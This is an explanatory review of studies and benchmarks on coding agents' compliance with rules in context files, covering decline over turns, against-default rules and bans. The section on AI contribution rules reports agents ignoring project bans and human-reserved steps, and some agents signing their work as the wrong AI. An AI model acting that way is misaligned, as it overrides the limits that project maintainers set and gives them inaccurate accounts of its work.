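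The type of file explains part of the pattern. These projects divide their code into pages, layouts (the frame that several pages share) and components, which are reusable parts such as a menu or a chart. In page and layout files, the agent kept marking its functions throughout the session. In component files, it did not:

| Component files in | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
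| Analytics dashboard | 98% | 66% | 14% |
| Sidebar refactoring | 66% | 35% | 24% |
| Login system | 90% | 55% | 84% |

Across all tasks combined, compliance seems to rise again late in the session. On the dashboard and sidebar tasks, this is mostly because the agent was by then writing more pages and layouts, where it followed the rule anyway, while its compliance on components kept falling. Suppose an agent always marks 90% of the functions in pages and 20% of those in components. If a fifth of its functions are in pages and the rest in components, its overall rate is 34%. If the share in pages later rises to three fifths, the overall rate is 62%, although the agent has not become any better at following the rule.

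The same reasoning could explain some of the decline. The researcher found that the functions changed over a session in length, position in the file and how many fitted on a single line. If an agent tends to leave very short helper functions unmarked and writes more of them later, compliance will fall even if session length has no effect. The figures for component files don't settle this, because those files can also contain both large and small functions. To separate the two effects, the researcher would have had to request the same kind of function early in some sessions and late in others, but didn't.

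Still, time alone seems to explain compliance poorly. Compliance rates differed in sessions with more steps or higher costs, but the link weakened once the researcher accounted for the task. The amount of code the agent had written predicted compliance better.

### Differences between tasks, projects and models

Compliance was 45.1% on the sidebar task and 71.3% on the dashboard task, though the two produced similar numbers of functions. That 26.2-point gap is more than three times the largest gap in compliance between file lengths. The sidebar was the only task in which the agent mainly had to change existing code. That might make the rule harder to follow, since existing functions have no marker and the agent has to add one even when it makes only a small change. But the two tasks also differ in subject, in the number of files involved and in the kinds of functions they need. This one comparison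 therefore can't show that the rule is harder to follow when editing than when writing from scratch, and the researcher doesn't claim that it is.

Compliance also differed between projects. With the same model, harness and file arrangement, it was 67.7% on the template and 56.7% on Umami. Umami is larger, but its structure and code are also different, so size may not be the reason.

Opus 4.6 did worse than Sonnet 4.6 at the same settings (54.9% against 67.7%), although it was the more capable and expensive model. This result gives developers no reason to assume that the strongest model follows rules best. It comes from one rule on one project, though, and could differ elsewhere.

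Opus 4.7 had the highest figure, 82.0%. It had almost the same result, 81.2%, in a condition meant to be difficult, with the rule in the middle of the file and the contradicting ban in a second file. The experiment can't show whether the improvement over earlier model versions came from the model, the harness or the extra reasoning, because Opus 4.7 needed a newer version of Claude Code. That version turned on adaptive thinking by default, a setting in which the model decides how much to reason before it acts.

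Another problem with the 82.0% is that Opus 4.7 wrote no code in 38 of its 150 sessions. It replied with a question instead, and the session ended because nobody was there to answer. All but two of these sessions were on the login and sidebar tasks, so the average for Opus 4.7 includes fewer functions from the sidebar task, where Sonnet 4.6 had its worst results. Despite its high average, Opus 4.7 also showed a steeper decline within sessions than the other two models.

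### Limits of the result

The researcher noticed the decline while looking through the data and hadn't planned to test for it. Chance is very unlikely to explain it, because the estimate is about fifteen times its standard error. The greater risk is that the decline reflects something particular to these tasks, which only a new experiment could rule out. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports a preregistered test of whether agents break more rules by the third step of a task than at the first. The result was inconclusive (2.18 more flagged problems per 100 added lines, with an interval from −0.08 to 4.96), and every problem the automatic checks flagged turned out to be a false alarm.

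Each session in the marker experiment also had only one user prompt. The median session produced 18 functions and the longest produced 81. The experiment didn't test compliance over several user turns, or after the harness compacts the history and puts a fresh copy of CLAUDE.md into the context, which might restore compliance for a while. All the sessions ran in Claude Code with Claude models older than Claude Fable 5.2, so Codex and other agents could behave differently.

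The rule that functions "MUST begin with" the marker was worded the same way throughout. That wording is about as firm as an instruction can be, but the comment it required was of no use to the program. An agent might take more care over a rule with a visible purpose, or less over one that it has to interpret.

The results are hard to apply to rules against needless comments, mainly because this rule requires a comment. Compliance may have declined for at least two reasons, which lead to opposite expectations for a ban. The agent may gradually return to its usual way of writing functions, which doesn't include a marker. In that case, a model that comments heavily by default would add more and more comments under a ban as the session went on. Or the agent may neglect a small extra chore while it concentrates on the task. A ban involves no such chore, so compliance would stay the same or even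 improve. The marker experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because both predict the same code, functions without the marker.

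## Benchmarks of rule-following over many turns

In the marker experiment, Claude Code received one prompt and worked until it finished. Developers usually follow up with corrections, requests for more features, and changes to what they asked for earlier. Several benchmarks from 2026 imitate this by giving the agent a series of user requests in one session, during which it builds on its own code. A request can add a standing rule or replace an old one, and after every turn the researchers check all the rules then in force.

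Suppose the context file requires function names in snake case (`retry_delay`, not `retryDelay`). In turn 2, the user asks for a search box and adds that all comments must be in English. In turn 4, the user asks for a chart and wants comments in Chinese from now on. The check after turn 4 covers snake case and Chinese comments, since the Chinese rule has replaced the English one. An agent that applies each rule only in the turn when it is given will do well at first and worse at every later check.

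### One hundred projects with accumulating rules

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 projects of this kind, mostly web pages, applications and data analysis. A project has 7.04 turns and 91.33 rule checks on average. About 13 rules are active in each turn, and a rule is counted once for every turn it is active. The context file starts with up to eight rules and each request adds or replaces at most two, so a seven-turn project has no more than about 22 different rules.

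Language models wrote most of the material. Gemini 3.1 Pro expanded short task descriptions into sequences of five to ten requests. Seed-2.0-Pro, a model from ByteDance, then added rules to the context file and the requests, starting from 190 hand-collected examples. Seventeen reviewers with university training removed sequences that were unclear, contradictory or impossible.

The rules cover the content of files and replies, language, quantities, code style, file handling and workflow. Some are ordinary, such as four-space indentation or a clean run of the linter ESLint. Few developers would write some of the others, such as the rules that every code file must contain exactly four comment lines and that every reply must end with "meow~". The researchers told Seed-2.0-Pro to choose rules that an agent would probably break if nobody stated them. Most of the rules should therefore go against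 the agent's defaults, so scores should be lower than for a typical context file.

Scripts check the rules that a program can verify. For the rest, a judge agent (DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in Claude Code) inspects the project and a log of the tested agent's actions. The judge is told to be strict, so a single exception counts as a failure to follow the rule.

### Scores by turn

All 11 models ran in Claude Code, and each followed a smaller share of the rules in later turns. The table gives the results for seven of them, in percent.

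| Model | Rules followed, turns 1–2 | Turns 5–6 | Turns 9–10 | Average | Turns with every rule followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8 | 77.9 | 76.1 | 80.4 | 12.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4 | 76.8 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 8.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 81.3 | 74.7 | 72.2 | 76.5 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.6 | 72.7 | 67.7 | 74.7 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6 | 67.7 | 58.2 | 71.0 | 11.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4 | 62.5 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 1.9 |
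| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 57.7 | 50.5 | 60.6 | 1.1 |

Even GLM-5.2, the best model tested, missed about 20% of the rules. Several of the researchers work at Zhipu AI, which makes GLM-5.2, so its narrow lead over Claude Opus 4.6 deserves some caution. The decline over turns is harder to dismiss because it appears in every model.

The decline could occur even if agents don't forget rules, because many of the checks cover the whole project, which grows with every turn. Suppose an agent consistently gives 98% of its functions the docstring that a rule requires. The chance that every function complies is 82% in a project with 10 functions (0.98^10), but 36% in one with 50. An unrepaired violation can also fail the same check in every later turn. Projects have between five and ten turns, so the figures for turns 9 and 10 come from only some of them.

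These effects should apply to all models, though, and the models differ a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 started within a point of each other, but by turns 9 and 10 Gemini had lost 23.4 points and Opus 6.2. Some of Gemini's decline must therefore come from how it handles a long session, whether it neglects older rules or leaves its own violations in place. The marker experiment also found a decline, in that case within a single turn. The sizes of the two declines can't be compared, because one result counts functions and the other counts rules.

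### Why almost every turn contains a violation

Most models followed all the active rules in fewer than 10% of turns. This sounds much worse than an 80% compliance rate, but the second figure largely follows from the first. If an agent follows each of *n* rules with probability *p*, and success on one rule has no bearing on another, then

chance of following all of them = *p*^*n*

If an agent follows each of 13 rules 80% of the time, and violations are independent, it will follow all 13 in about 5.5% of its turns (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). To follow all 13 in half of its turns, it would have to follow each rule almost 95% of the time.

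The same arithmetic makes the share of rules followed a better measure of decline than the all-rules score. If a model follows each rule 85% of the time throughout a session while the number of active rules grows from 10 to 20, its chance of a perfect turn falls from 20% to 4%. In the benchmark, eight of the 11 models had no perfect turns after turn 6, but much of that drop would have happened even with steady compliance.

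Independence is only an approximation. An agent with 80% average compliance could have no perfect turns, if it misses two or three rules in every turn, or 80% perfect turns, if it follows every rule in four turns out of five and none in the fifth. GLM-5.2's 12.7% is about twice what the formula gives for its 80.4% compliance. Part of the difference comes from averaging over turns with different numbers of rules. If half the turns had 8 rules and half had 18, the average would still be 13, but 80% compliance would produce 9.3% perfect turns instead of 5.5%, because most of the perfect turns would come from the short lists. Failures also tend to cluster, since one difficult request or badly organised file can lead to several violations at once while other turns have none.

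Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest example. Based on its average compliance of 71.0%, it would be expected to follow every rule in about 1% of turns. It did so in 11.1%, more than Claude Opus 4.6, which followed more rules overall. Gemini followed every rule in 28.1% of the first two turns and in none after turn 6. Developers who give short tasks could reasonably prefer a different model from those who work in long sessions.

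Rules can also interfere with each other. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models short Python problems with up to six style rules, such as a maximum line length or a docstring in each function. They then tried to predict how often a model would follow all six by multiplying the success rates for each rule. The predictions were off by 31 percentage points on average when the rates came from testing each rule alone, but by only one point when they came from tests with all six rules present. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to the line length 99% of the time when that was the only rule and 20% of the time alongside five others. These models are now old, but a model may still follow a comment rule less often in a long context file than when the rule is tested by itself.

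Wen and colleagues compared samples of the automatic verdicts with human ones. The scripts and the judge agent each agreed with the humans about 92% of the time. That is good enough for the average compliance rate, where wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. Errors matter more for perfect turns, because a single wrong failure among the 13 verdicts stops a turn from counting as perfect. If the judge's errors are split evenly between wrong passes and wrong failures, it fails about 5% of the rules that an agent did follow. A turn in which the agent followed all 13 rules would then count as perfect only about half the time. Some flawed turns would also count as perfect by mistake, so the published figures may not be far off overall, but small differences between models mean little.

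Judges can be much less accurate than this. On writing tasks with five rules, Harada and colleagues found that GPT-4o, judging without tools, marked 81.5% of answers as following every rule, when exact checks showed that 57.4% did. The judge agent in the newer benchmark is a stronger model and can open files and run commands, which probably explains most of the improvement.

### Style, comments and counting

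Agents complied almost perfectly with rules on file encoding and file location, which they can satisfy once when they create a file. They did poorly on rules about naming and programming style (the latter are called "paradigm" rules in the benchmark and include limits on over-engineering). Wen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of keeping a whole project consistent across files and turns.

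Compliance with quantity rules was also very low. Under the rule that every file must contain exactly four comment lines, an agent can comply when it creates a file, then break the rule by adding a function with one comment. To keep to the rule, it has to count the comments in every file it touches after every edit. For a developer who wants fewer comments, a specific number is easier to check than "few", but these results suggest that agents are bad at keeping to one.

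The benchmark has a separate category for comment language, but Wen and colleagues don't discuss how well agents did on it. Agents may not have done as well as they did on file encoding, because they choose the encoding once per file but have to apply a language rule to each new comment. In that respect, the rule is closer to a naming convention.

The harness made a moderate difference. Eight of the models also ran in OpenCode, an open-source alternative to Claude Code. There, GLM-5.2's compliance dropped from 80.4% to 76.8% and its share of perfect turns from 12.7% to 6.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's compliance fell from 70.0% to 63.7%, while Seed-2.0-Pro and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better in OpenCode. The best models ranked highest in both harnesses.

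Wen and colleagues also found that rule-following declined more slowly over turns in OpenCode than in Claude Code, and attributed this to how OpenCode manages context. Six of the eight models showed the slower decline, but four of those six still followed fewer rules in turns 9 and 10 in OpenCode than in Claude Code. Those four declined more slowly mainly because they started lower, so a developer would gain nothing from this.

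### Rules in the context file and rules in messages

Agents followed rules from the context file more steadily than rules from user messages. When a rule came from a user message, agents complied less if it replaced an earlier rule than if it was new. Both results are averages over all 11 models.

The first result is useful to developers, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the file and the messages contained different rules. The rules in the file also applied from the start, so the agent could write all its code to fit them. When a message adds a rule in turn 5, the agent has already written four turns of code without it and may have to change that code.

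The researchers dealt with both problems in a smaller trial on 30 projects. They moved the rules, unchanged, from the context file to the system prompt or the first user message. Compliance was usually best when the rules stayed in the file, and the other two places were about equal. So the location itself seems to matter, at least in Claude Code.

One possible reason is that the harness supplies the file again. Claude Code does so after it compacts a long session, whereas a rule from an early message can disappear. This would explain why the file does better than the first message, but not why it does better than the system prompt, which also survives compaction. Perhaps agents open the file again while they explore the project, which they can't do with a system prompt. Or perhaps their training included many files with this name and trained them to give such files more weight. The trial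 can't distinguish between these explanations.

A rule in the context file holds up well over time, but a careless user request can still override it. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small set of 32 tasks with deliberate contradictions. When the user's request contradicted the context file, the eight models tested followed the request in 67% to 96% of cases. This is consistent with OpenAI's published ranking of instructions, in which a later instruction overrides an earlier one of equal rank.

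A rule that replaces an earlier one is probably hard to follow because the old instruction remains in the conversation, where it can still influence the agent, and because the project is full of code that follows the old rule. In the example at the start of this section, an agent in turn 4 has an instruction to comment in English, a newer one to comment in Chinese, and two turns' worth of English comments in the files it is editing. The difficulty also appears outside coding. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested 1,400 general conversations of 50 turns each. Accuracy fell as the conversations went on, and it dropped by more than 9% when rules were added or replaced at random points.

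An earlier study by Zhong and colleagues seems to contradict these findings. They gave models up to five code rules, either all at once or one per turn, and checked the final program against all of them. On average, the models were more likely to follow every rule when the rules came one at a time, by 3 to 4.5 percentage points on practical programming tasks and about 8 on contest problems. However, each turn in their study only required the model to make a short program fit one new rule, while in the newer benchmark the agent also had to build a feature. More turns do not by themselves harm compliance, and devoting a turn to a rule can improve it.

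However, with five rules on the practical tasks, the models lost 9.3% of their original test score when the rules came in separate turns and 5.8% when they came together. They also followed the most recent rule best, possibly because later revisions sometimes undid earlier ones.

### Finished tasks with broken rules

An agent can deliver working software and still ignore the developer's rules. OctoBench, a benchmark by Ding and colleagues, is designed to distinguish completing the task from following the rules. It has 217 tasks in 34 prepared projects and runs them in the Claude Code, Kilo and Droid harnesses. Most tasks consist of one user request, so the session continues mainly through the agent's own chain of actions. The instructions come from system prompts, context files, skills, stored notes on earlier work, tool descriptions and the request itself. Each task has about 33 yes-or-no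 checks, and three language models judge them.

The eight models passed between 79.8% and 85.6% of the individual checks, but they passed every check on only 9.7% to 28.1% of the tasks. This is a gap between following most instructions and following all of them, which the many-rules calculation would predict. Ding and colleagues present it as a gap between solving tasks and following rules, but their paper gives no separate success rate for the tasks. About one check in eight tested whether the agent had written the required code.

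The calculation predicts a larger gap than the one observed. If Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, had passed each of 33 checks independently with a probability of 85.6%, it would have passed all of them on 0.6% of tasks, but it did so on 28.1%. Many of the checks must have been easy for it, with its failures concentrated in a minority of tasks or in a few difficult kinds of instruction.

The results by Wen and colleagues are more useful for the comparison that Ding and colleagues had in mind, because they scored features and rules separately for six models. Claude Opus 4.6 had correctly built 90.2% of the requested features by the end of its projects, but followed 78.6% of the rules along the way. GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 also did better on features, by 2 to 7 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus did slightly better on rules. So agents aren't always better at building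 features than at following rules. But the gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.6, which built the best software, and its users would be the least likely to notice broken rules from the way the program runs.

OctoBench results also suggest that scores depend heavily on which rules are tested. In Kilo and Droid, models passed 89% to 99% of the checks on rules from AGENTS.md files, well above the 61% to 80% average compliance in the benchmark with accumulating rules. Ding and colleagues left the files intact, and the files contained ordinary conventions, such as type annotations and file names, some of which an agent would follow without being told. There were only 25 such tasks, from three projects, so the exact range is uncertain. Still, a compliance estimate of 80% is probably too low for a context file of common conventions, and 95% is too high for one meant to change an agent's habits. In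 their own multi-turn benchmark, Huang and colleagues likewise found that all 12 models they tested were less accurate on rules that went against the models' default behavior.

Thirteen active rules is not unusual, since a typical set of agent instructions runs to about 800 words. The projects by Wen and colleagues are unusual because most of their rules go against the agent's habits and apply to nearly everything it does, and because each request adds more rules. In a real context file, many lines are irrelevant to the current task.

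Ding and colleagues found that the share of tasks in which the agent passed every check generally fell as runs got longer, except with Claude Opus 4.5. However, they compared different tasks, and agents need more steps for harder ones, so this is weaker evidence of decline than scores taken at successive points in the same projects.

### Problems that the agent creates for itself

In a long session, an agent has to build on its own earlier work. In *EVOCODE-BENCH*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much harm this does. They wrote 26 programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 successive requests (227 requests in total), and tested 13 models. After each request, automatic tests checked the new requirement and all earlier ones still in force. The tests only ran the program and did not check code style, so the results apply to comment rules only by analogy.

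Each model worked under two conditions. In one, it built on its own code throughout, and the run ended at the first failed test. In the other, it started each request from a correct solution to all earlier requests. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78.9% of the requests from the correct starting point, but scored 44.0% when it built on its own work, even with credit for the best of four attempts. For most models, the gap was between 22 and 40 points.

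Shen and colleagues conclude that flaws in the agent's own code cause much of the gap, but the scoring exaggerates it. A run stops at the first failure, and every remaining request counts as failed although the agent never attempted it. Even if its earlier code did no harm, an agent with an 80% chance of completing each request would average only 38% in a single run of nine requests. The best of four runs would score between 38% and 76%, depending on whether the runs tend to fail at the same point. The 44.0% for Opus is within that range.

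The same problem affects another of their main results, that models could solve 57% of failed requests when given a correct starting point. The agent appears never to have reached most of those failed requests.

The failures are better evidence. Shen and colleagues classified each one by its main cause and confirmed the labels by hand. Most often, the agent had not met a current requirement. Breaking a feature that had worked before caused 2.4% of the failures when a request only added something new, and 11.2% when it corrected earlier behaviour. When a request overturned an earlier decision, 14.9% of the failures came from old behaviour that the agent had left in the program.

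In one task, for example, the agent builds a tool that records a checksum for each data file in a field named `blake2b`. Several requests later, the user asks the agent to replace that field with two others, `checksum` and `algorithm`. The agent may add the new fields but forget to remove the old one. It can make the same mistake when the user replaces a comment rule. It may write new comments in Chinese, as the latest message requires, but leave the English ones from turn 2 unchanged.

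## Which rules fail: tests of rules that oppose defaults or ask for restraint

Most benchmarks don't separate rules that change an agent's behaviour from those it would have followed anyway. Developers write rules to change what an agent does, so they need to know how often it follows rules it would otherwise break. Huang and colleagues at ByteDance's Seed research group designed Harness-IF to measure this.

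### Testing what an agent does without the rule

Huang and colleagues tested whether a rule opposes a default by running the same task without the rule on nine model versions. They counted a behaviour as the default if at least five of the nine showed it. A rule is against-default ("against-prior" in the paper) if most of the models broke it when it wasn't stated. Of the 642 rules in the benchmark's library, 282 are against-default, 115 match the default and 245 are neutral.

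The benchmark has 60 coding tasks with several user turns each. Every task comes with 25 to 35 rules, but only 10 to 27 of them can be scored because the others never apply. Twelve models each did every task three times, which produced 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts on 256 different rules.

Ordinary accuracy is the share of these verdicts that are passes. Against-prior accuracy is the same share, calculated from the against-default rules alone:

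against-prior accuracy = *p* / (*p* + *f*)

Here *p* is the number of times an agent followed an against-default rule, and *f* is the number of times it broke one. Suppose an agent receives ten verdicts, five of them on against-default rules. It followed the rule in three of those five cases and in all five of the others. Its accuracy is 8/10, or 80%, but its against-prior accuracy is 3/5, or 60%.

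### Every model did worse on against-default rules

Accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, and against-prior accuracy from 66.1% to 78.6%. The table shows results for seven of the 12 models, in percent, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Model | Accuracy | Against-prior accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9 | 78.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5 | 78.5 | 4.0 |
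| GLM-5.1 | 78.8 | 75.2 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 | 69.8 | 5.6 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6 | 66.1 | 7.4 |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 5.9 |

The gaps run from 3.6 to 7.4 points, which understates the difference between the two kinds of rule, because ordinary accuracy already includes the against-default rules. In the ten-verdict example, the gap is 20 points, but the agent followed 60% of the against-default rules and 100% of the others, a difference of 40. If *s* is the share of verdicts that concern against-default rules, then

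difference between the two kinds of rule = gap / (1 − *s*)

In Harness-IF, the average model followed roughly 72% of the against-default rules and 84% of the others, a difference of about 12 points. These figures follow from the average gap of 5.8 points between compliance with all rules and compliance with against-default rules, which account for just over half of the verdicts (*s* = 0.517, or 19,449 of 37,616).

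Most models would break these rules if nobody stated them. Writing a rule down usually works, with 72% compliance, but it still fails more than a quarter of the time.

A high overall score can also mislead a developer who mainly wants to change an agent's habits. Claude Opus 4.7 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3.4 points overall but by only 0.1 on against-default rules. Nearly all of its lead came from rules that were neutral or matched the defaults. This is a reason to check both the overall and against-default scores, but it doesn't show that the two models are equal, since Huang and colleagues warn that their data can't reliably rank neighbouring models.

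### How much depends on the labels and the judge

The nine-model test supplied the label for 44.1% of the against-default verdicts. For another 46.5%, Huang and colleagues relied on labels that curators had assigned earlier, and the origin of the remaining 9.4% is unknown. The gap doesn't seem to come from curators labelling difficult-looking rules as against-default, because the average gap was larger (11.8 points) on the rules that the test had labelled.

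The labels are slightly circular, because five of the nine test models used to produce them were also among the 12 that the benchmark scored. But the average gap was almost the same for the seven scored models not used for labelling (5.6 points) as for the other five (6.1 points).

The judge model, GPT-5.2, is a bigger worry, since most of the verdicts depend on it. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 re-judge a sample of 200 verdicts. On the 116 where both judges reached a clear result, they agreed 62.1% of the time, not much better than chance. The exact percentages could therefore be quite different with another judge.

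The gap also appears without the judge, however. Fixed checks alone produced 5,013 verdicts, and on these every model again did worse on against-default rules, by an average of 13.1 points relative to its overall accuracy. Part of the increase is arithmetic, because only 19% of these verdicts concern against-default rules, so they lower the overall accuracy less. The formula above gives a difference of about 16 points between the two kinds of rule, compared with 12 for the full set.

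Code style rules ranked in the middle, with models following 79.2% of them on average, ranging from 68.8% to 93.5%. Models did best on quantitative limits (82.6%) and worst on output control (70.9%), which includes rules about the language and format of a reply. Huang and colleagues quote no comment rule in their paper and don't report against-prior accuracy separately for code style. Their closest example is a task where two agents wrote an extra documentation file despite an explicit ban. The task prompted explanation, as most code does for a model that comments heavily.

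### A few habits cause most of the failures

In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) found a similar but very uneven gap. Tang gave seven combinations of models 12 programming tasks with six rules each, and marked two rules per task in advance as contrary to what models usually do. The models followed 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of the contrary ones.

Of the 47 violations, 36 came from two rules about styling web pages. Both required styling to go in a separate file, but models usually write it directly into the page's code. Models broke one of these rules in 81% of runs and the other in 90%. The task with the 81% rate also required a single output file, which is hard to reconcile with separate styling, so the test's design may have caused some of the violations. The other 22 contrary rules accounted for at most ten violations in total.

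Tang then gave one model, Claude Opus, four more tasks with eight bans on common Python tools and techniques. It never broke a ban in three of the tasks. In the fourth, it broke the ban on `urllib`, Python's standard package for working with web addresses, in all nine runs. It wrote its own network code, as the ban required, but still used `urllib` to split an address into parts. Perhaps it took the ban to cover only network requests, not the whole package.

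These results suggest that average compliance with rules that oppose a model's defaults poorly predicts compliance with any one of them. A model may follow most of these rules every time and break a few almost every time, depending on how strong each default is. Compliance with comment bans seems to vary similarly between models. In the single-response experiments, some models dropped nearly all their comments and others kept most of them.

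### Rules that require and rules that forbid

Huang and colleagues also sorted the 8,440 violations in their benchmark by the type of rule broken. In 77.1% of them, the agent did too little, breaking a rule that required an action or set a minimum. In 20.8%, it did too much, breaking a rule that forbade an action or set a maximum. The remaining 2.1% were violations of mild preferences.

Most of the rules require something, so the larger number of violations among them doesn't by itself show that agents are better at holding back than at doing what a rule requires. Agents broke requirements and minimums in 23.8% of 27,306 verdicts, and prohibitions and maximums in 20.8% of 8,443. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference in the number of violations mostly to the mix of rules. Agents broke only 9.4% of preferences, probably in part because a rule like "prefer short comments" is hard to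 break outright.

A difference of three points means little, because the two groups contain different rules and may differ in how many oppose a default. The 20.8% still suggests that neglect of small chores, one possible explanation for the decline in the `// @tracked` experiment, isn't the only reason agents break rules. A ban usually requires no extra work, although some maximums do, such as keeping a file under a certain length.

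### When the rule is to stop

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) found much worse compliance with prohibitions. It tested four kinds of rules that many open-source projects now have for AI-generated contributions: bans, requirements to disclose the use of AI, requirements to run certain checks before submitting, and rules that reserve a step for a human. The study took 106 bug reports from 49 projects with such rules. Four agents had to fix the bugs and prepare pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project.

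Without help, the agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs, so they rarely knew the rules. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested the agents with the exact rule copied into AGENTS.md, a file they had set every agent to load at the start. In a separate condition, they sent any agent that had broken a rule one message naming the rule and telling it to correct its submission. The table gives the percentage of runs that complied. The figures after feedback include runs that had complied without it.

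| Rule and condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (OpenCode) | GPT-5.3-Codex (Codex) | GPT-5.5 (Codex) | Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the checks: no help | 54 | 4 | 92 | 42 |
| Rule in AGENTS.md | 46 | 8 | 92 | 42 |
| After feedback | 97 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Disclose AI use: no help | 23 | 17 | 40 | 37 |
| Rule in AGENTS.md | 20 | 60 | 76 | 77 |
| After feedback | 81 | 55 | 96 | 97 |
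| Refuse to contribute: no help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule in AGENTS.md | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| After feedback | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |

The agents refused in 3 of 116 runs when the ban was in AGENTS.md. When a message told them directly to withdraw a finished contribution, they withdrew it in 13 of 117 runs. When a rule reserved a step for a human, none of the 37 valid runs complied without help, and feedback changed the outcome in only three, all with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent had nine or ten of these runs, so each agent's true rate is very uncertain.

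Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work but not instructions that undo it. Their figures only partly support this. Copying the rule into AGENTS.md didn't make any agent run the checks noticeably more often, even though the rule only adds a step. With the rule in its input, GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks in 2 of 26 runs, then every time after one message pointing out the violation. So an agent can also ignore a written requirement to do more.

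Reluctance to undo finished work cannot be the main reason agents ignored the bans either. When the ban was in AGENTS.md from the start, agents had nothing to undo, yet they refused even less often than they withdrew finished work when the ban came later. The paper's claim that stronger models resist withdrawal more is also weak. It rests partly on GPT-5.5 withdrawing in 0 of 30 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30, and that difference could easily be chance.

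GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes disclosed the wrong AI, signing their work as Claude. A script that only checked whether a disclosure was present would have passed these runs.

### Why the two studies don't conflict

Agents broke about a fifth of the prohibitions and maximums in Harness-IF, but almost always broke the bans on AI contributions. This is probably because an agent can obey a ban on extra documentation files and still finish its task, but can obey a ban on AI contributions only by leaving the user's request undone. An agent that carries on may be following OpenAI's published ranking, which puts the user's later request above the context file. It could still have told the user about the ban, but the study counted only an explicit refusal on policy grounds as compliance.

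Agents are better at leaving code alone when doing so counts as success. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that developers had already fixed, so the correct response was to leave the program's code unchanged. Given only the bug report, the five models made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. When given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone in 65.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 60.5%. An instruction to reproduce the bug first barely changed Sonnet's rate (65.5%) and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's to 47.5%. Adding an instruction to report that the bug was gone and make no changes raised the rates to 80.5% for Sonnet and 88.5% for GPT-5.4 mini.

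Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone in about 80% of runs with either of the two longer instructions. It often made a change even after recognising that none was needed, unless the instructions presented "no change" as an acceptable result. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect when agents met an obstacle that only a human could remove. Giving them a tool for handing the task over cut the share of runs that used up their whole budget from 34.0% to 6.7%.

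However, permission to do nothing also made agents more likely to leave faulty code alone. On 150 bugs that an earlier attempt had failed to fix properly, the same instruction raised the share of cases in which Sonnet wrongly made no change from 70.7% to 81.3%, and the share for GPT-5.4 mini from 77.3% to 93.6%. A limit on comments could similarly lead an agent to leave out the few comments that readers need.

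### Adding, removing and keeping comments

An agent can follow a rule such as "do not add comments" while carrying out almost any programming request, so the near-total failure of the contribution bans is a poor guide to how well such a rule will work. The prohibitions in Harness-IF are more similar to it. A developer using a model that comments heavily should expect it to follow the rule most of the time, with regular lapses.

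After a lapse, the agent can comply again only by deleting something, and models have more trouble with this. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) collected 200 changes from real projects in which the developer had only deleted lines. They gave 12 models the full file and a short request for the deletion. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks correctly (79.0%), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (74.0%), and Qwen3-30B completed the fewest (18.0%). For ten of the 12 models, most failures were incomplete deletions. In some of these, the model kept the unwanted code and added new code to work around it.

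More emphatic wording hardly helped. When Ebrahimi and colleagues told five of the models to delete the code completely and forbade any workaround, success rates changed by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Pointing out the relevant functions added at most 7 points. Only a list of the exact lines to delete helped every model, by 6.5 to 31.5 points, and it raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate to 97.7%. The models apparently understood that they should delete something but often misjudged which code to delete.

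The researchers picked hard cases, with at least three separate places to edit in files that were typically about 1,500 lines long, and they didn't score ordinary comments. Comments should be easier to delete than code, because nothing else in the program depends on them and a simple script can find them all. "Remove all comments" is also a much easier instruction than "remove redundant comments", because the agent doesn't have to decide which ones are redundant.

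*Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing that judgement. Logging statements record what a program is doing while it runs, and developers delete them when they are no longer useful. The study tested eight agent set-ups on 387 such clean-ups from real projects. The agents were told that some logging code should go, but not which code. They removed exactly the same logging code as the developers in 26.1% to 35.9% of tasks.

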